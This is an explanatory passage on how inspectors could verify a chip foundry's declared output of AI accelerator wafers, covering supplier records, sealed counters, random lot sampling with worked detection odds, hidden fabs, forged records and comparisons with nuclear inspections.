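An inspector could check a fab's declared wafer starts against suppliers' records of blank wafers sold to it. Five companies, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, make most of the world's 300 mm blanks, so most of the records would come from a few suppliers. The two numbers won't match exactly, because fabs also use blanks to test their machines and may polish and reuse them. Suppose the fab in the example bought 105,000 blanks and declared that 15,000 were for tests. If 1,000 of those 15,000 carried accelerators instead, they could provide 50,000 dies. The inspector could spot a large hidden production run from sales records, but would have to look at the test wafers too to catch a small one.

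An inspector could check the declared count against sealed counters installed on the lithography machines. The mask logs described earlier record the same events, but the foundry controls them. Each counter would register only wafers entering the machine, so it would reveal how busy the machine was but not the pattern or the recipe. The counters would include repeat exposures, so the inspector would still need the fab's records to explain the difference between their total and the declared count.

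An inspector can count wafers in process directly. The wafers travel in closed carriers that hold up to 25 each, so the 103,400 wafers in the example would fill at least 4,136 carriers. The foundry could send the inspector a list of every carrier and its contents before learning which ones the inspector would open. The inspector would then choose some carriers, open them, and compare the wafer numbers with the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a similar system of advance reports called mailbox declarations.

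A fab could hide good wafers by declaring them as scrap, since nobody expects to see scrapped wafers again. If all 2,400 scrapped wafers in the example were good accelerator wafers, they would hold 120,000 dies. To guard against this, the fab could keep its scrap in a locked room with a camera until an inspector watched staff destroy it. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for finished chips, under which even a broken chip would count as working until the CTB had certified its destruction.

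Shipments from a chip foundry are harder to monitor than shipments from a missile factory. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at the factory gates could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry one, and in some cases X-ray it. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so a full lot of 25 wafers, containing 1,250 accelerator dies, weighs just over three kilograms without its box. One person could carry it out. Inspectors would have to search small packages as well as trucks, or compare the fab's shipping records with what packaging plants received.

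Even if a foundry declares the right number of wafers, it could understate how many dies work and keep the undeclared ones. An inspector could check by choosing a few finished wafers and watching a technician test them again. If the map from a wafer's first test shows 44 good dies and the second test finds 50, the foundry has to explain the six extra dies. Testing machines aren't perfectly consistent, so one or two borderline dies might fail the first test and pass the second, but six on every wafer would be suspicious.

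Interviews could reveal what the records don't. To hide a lot, a foundry would usually need planners, technicians and shipping staff to cooperate or not notice, and separate interviews might produce conflicting stories. But Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government might stop employees from contacting inspectors, and employees who expect punishment may lie.

### How many lots would an inspector have to open?

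The material balance treats all wafers alike, so the inspector also has to check whether some lots contain accelerators under another product's name. Opening every lot would take too long, but a random sample works well if the cheating is extensive. If a share p of the lots is mislabeled and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of lots are mislabeled, each randomly chosen lot has a 99% chance of being correctly labeled. If an inspector checks 300 lots, the chance that all of them are correctly labeled is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabeled lot.

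The shared production line described earlier handles about 48,000 lots a year. The table shows what happens when the foundry mislabels fewer of them, and its last column accounts for the limited number of lots.

| Share mislabeled | Lots a year | Accelerator dies in them | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 480 | 600,000 | 95% | About 300 |
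| 0.5% | 240 | 300,000 | 78% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 60,000 | 26% | About 2,900 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 6,000 | 3% | About 21,600 |

A foundry that mislabeled one lot in a thousand would probably escape detection in 300 checks, even though the hidden dies could be enough for 30,000 two-die accelerators. Baker likewise notes that random sampling finds violations quickly only if compliant items don't vastly outnumber violating ones.

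The inspector can improve the odds by first ruling out phone wafers, which are easy to recognize. Suppose this leaves 8,000 lots with large dies that the foundry says are not accelerators, and all 48 mislabeled lots are among them. Checking 300 of these lots gives an 84% chance of finding at least one mislabeled lot, up from 26%. Checking only large-die lots would miss accelerators made from small chiplets, so the inspector should still check some of the other lots.

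Checking designs instead of lots can work even better. A foundry that disguises an accelerator as a network chip will normally use the same false description for every lot printed with that mask set. If the line runs 400 designs in a year, the inspector could examine one wafer of each, which would be certain to include the disguised design. The inspector would still need to check random lots to catch a foundry that occasionally runs accelerator wafers under the code of a real phone chip.

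All these percentages assume that the inspector recognizes an accelerator on sight. If inspectors recognized only half of the mislabeled lots they opened, the chance of detection in the 1% case would fall from 95% to 78%. The sample also has to come from a complete list, because an inspector can't randomly choose a lot that the foundry never wrote down. The wafer balance therefore has to come first.

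### Hidden fabs, false records and mislabeled designs

Even a perfect inspection of declared fabs would not find an undeclared one. The best evidence of an undeclared fab is likely to come from sales of chipmaking machines. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that countries track lithography equipment to detect each other's new fabs, then require verification measures at each one. Satellites can show construction, and governments could also track the relatively few engineers who know how to run an advanced process. If an agreement closes a fab, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that it stays closed.

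Scher and Thiergart think a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that secret fabs can't make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex. They expect secret production to become more feasible if breaking an agreement takes less computing power, since a smaller or less advanced fab might then be enough. Analysts know where some of the Chinese fabs linked to Huawei are, but not how much they produce, so the first step there would be to get those fabs declared.

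To detect false records, an inspector needs evidence that the foundry can't edit, such as suppliers' sales, the inspector's own counters and surprise counts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro as an example of how on-site inspections can also be forged. The case concerns alleged chip smuggling, not a fab, but a foundry could similarly prepare a few lots that match their records for a visit. The inspector should therefore choose the lots and read the wafer numbers in person.

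A mislabeled design can pass every test of the wafer balance because the wafers exist and the foundry has counted them, so somebody has to examine the chip itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that foundries can see much of a chip's design, and that experts can infer some of its performance from the design or a teardown. The layout doesn't determine the clock speed, so it would be safer to test some finished chips too. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country evaluate designs and test randomly selected chips under strict security. Their proposal concerns built-in control mechanisms, but the same group could also check whether a "network processor" is really an accelerator.

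### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Baker found no known major failures in the strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation, missile limits and test bans. The IAEA's older inspections, however, concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite them. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries, in three of them mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. A chip agreement that checked only declared fabs could also miss secret ones.

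Chips are in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear material. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nm in 2023. The paper also considers it possible in the near term to keep a registry that follows each AI chip from fabrication to destruction, which it compares to the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their material.

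But each fab handles far more items than a nuclear plant. The shared line in the example starts 100,000 wafers a month. Unlike plutonium, the products also change quickly. NVIDIA releases new accelerators every year or two and may revise the masks in between, so an inspector's list of designs could be out of date within months.

Chips also leave no trace like the particles from uranium enrichment, which inspectors can detect some distance from the machines. If a fab removes a batch of wafers before an inspection, inspectors will find nothing in the air or on the walls to show what was printed on them.

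Commercial secrets are also a bigger obstacle for AI inspections than for nuclear ones. Nuclear inspectors can usually verify an agreement without learning much about how a country designs its centrifuges or missiles. Baker considers it unclear whether AI inspections could protect designs equally well. At a foundry, even the total numbers of wafers and good dies are sensitive.

The precision an inspector needs depends on the agreement. Scher and colleagues want monitoring for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A single missing lot of H100 wafers could supply more than 70 such groups, so their plan would need nearly perfect records, and "relatively easy" seems optimistic. An agreement that covers only data centers of 100,000 accelerators could tolerate several missing lots, so a wafer balance and a few hundred well-chosen checks might be enough.

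### Protecting the foundry's secrets

An inspector with full access would see recipes, yields and unreleased designs that are valuable to competitors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, says an ideal scheme would show that a country is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

Resident inspectors could see the records on site and report only the total and any discrepancies. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. An inspector who worked at a fab every day would learn what normal production looks like and could easily make surprise counts. The inspector could also steal secrets or later take a job with a competitor, so TSMC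 might insist on a long ban on working elsewhere in the industry.

A government could also leave the inspection to a neutral body. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent verification bodies and privacy-protecting ways to share data. The paper mainly addresses tampering, not counting, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends concentrating the strictest checks on the most important chips, which for a count would mean large compute dies and the lots most easily confused with them.

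Digital fingerprints could let the inspector check lot records without seeing all of them. Each day, the foundry would run every record through a function that turns it into a short code, and give the inspector only the codes. If the inspector later picked lot 3,017, the foundry would show that record, and the inspector would check that it still produced the same code. The foundry couldn't change the record afterwards without being caught. A matching code doesn't prove that the record was true when the foundry made it, so the inspector would still have to open the carrier.

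The least intrusive option is for inspectors to stay outside the foundry, as INF inspectors did at missile factories, and check only what enters and leaves. This protects the foundry's recipes but makes it harder to identify the chip designs, so it would have to be combined with chip tests elsewhere.

None of the four proposals cites a precedent from a chip fab, and there is no well-known case of resident inspectors or gate monitoring being used to verify a fab's output. The nearest precedent for outside inspectors is in fabs that make chips for bank cards and passports, where visiting security auditors check, among other things, that staff track and destroy rejected dies. The foundry wants to pass because its customers require the certificate, so the audits are not designed to catch a government helping a fab hide production.

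From the 1990s until the early 2010s, many chipmakers sent their wafer capacity and wafer starts to a statistics programme called SICAS, which published only industry totals. Participation was voluntary, and the programme sent no inspectors to check the numbers.
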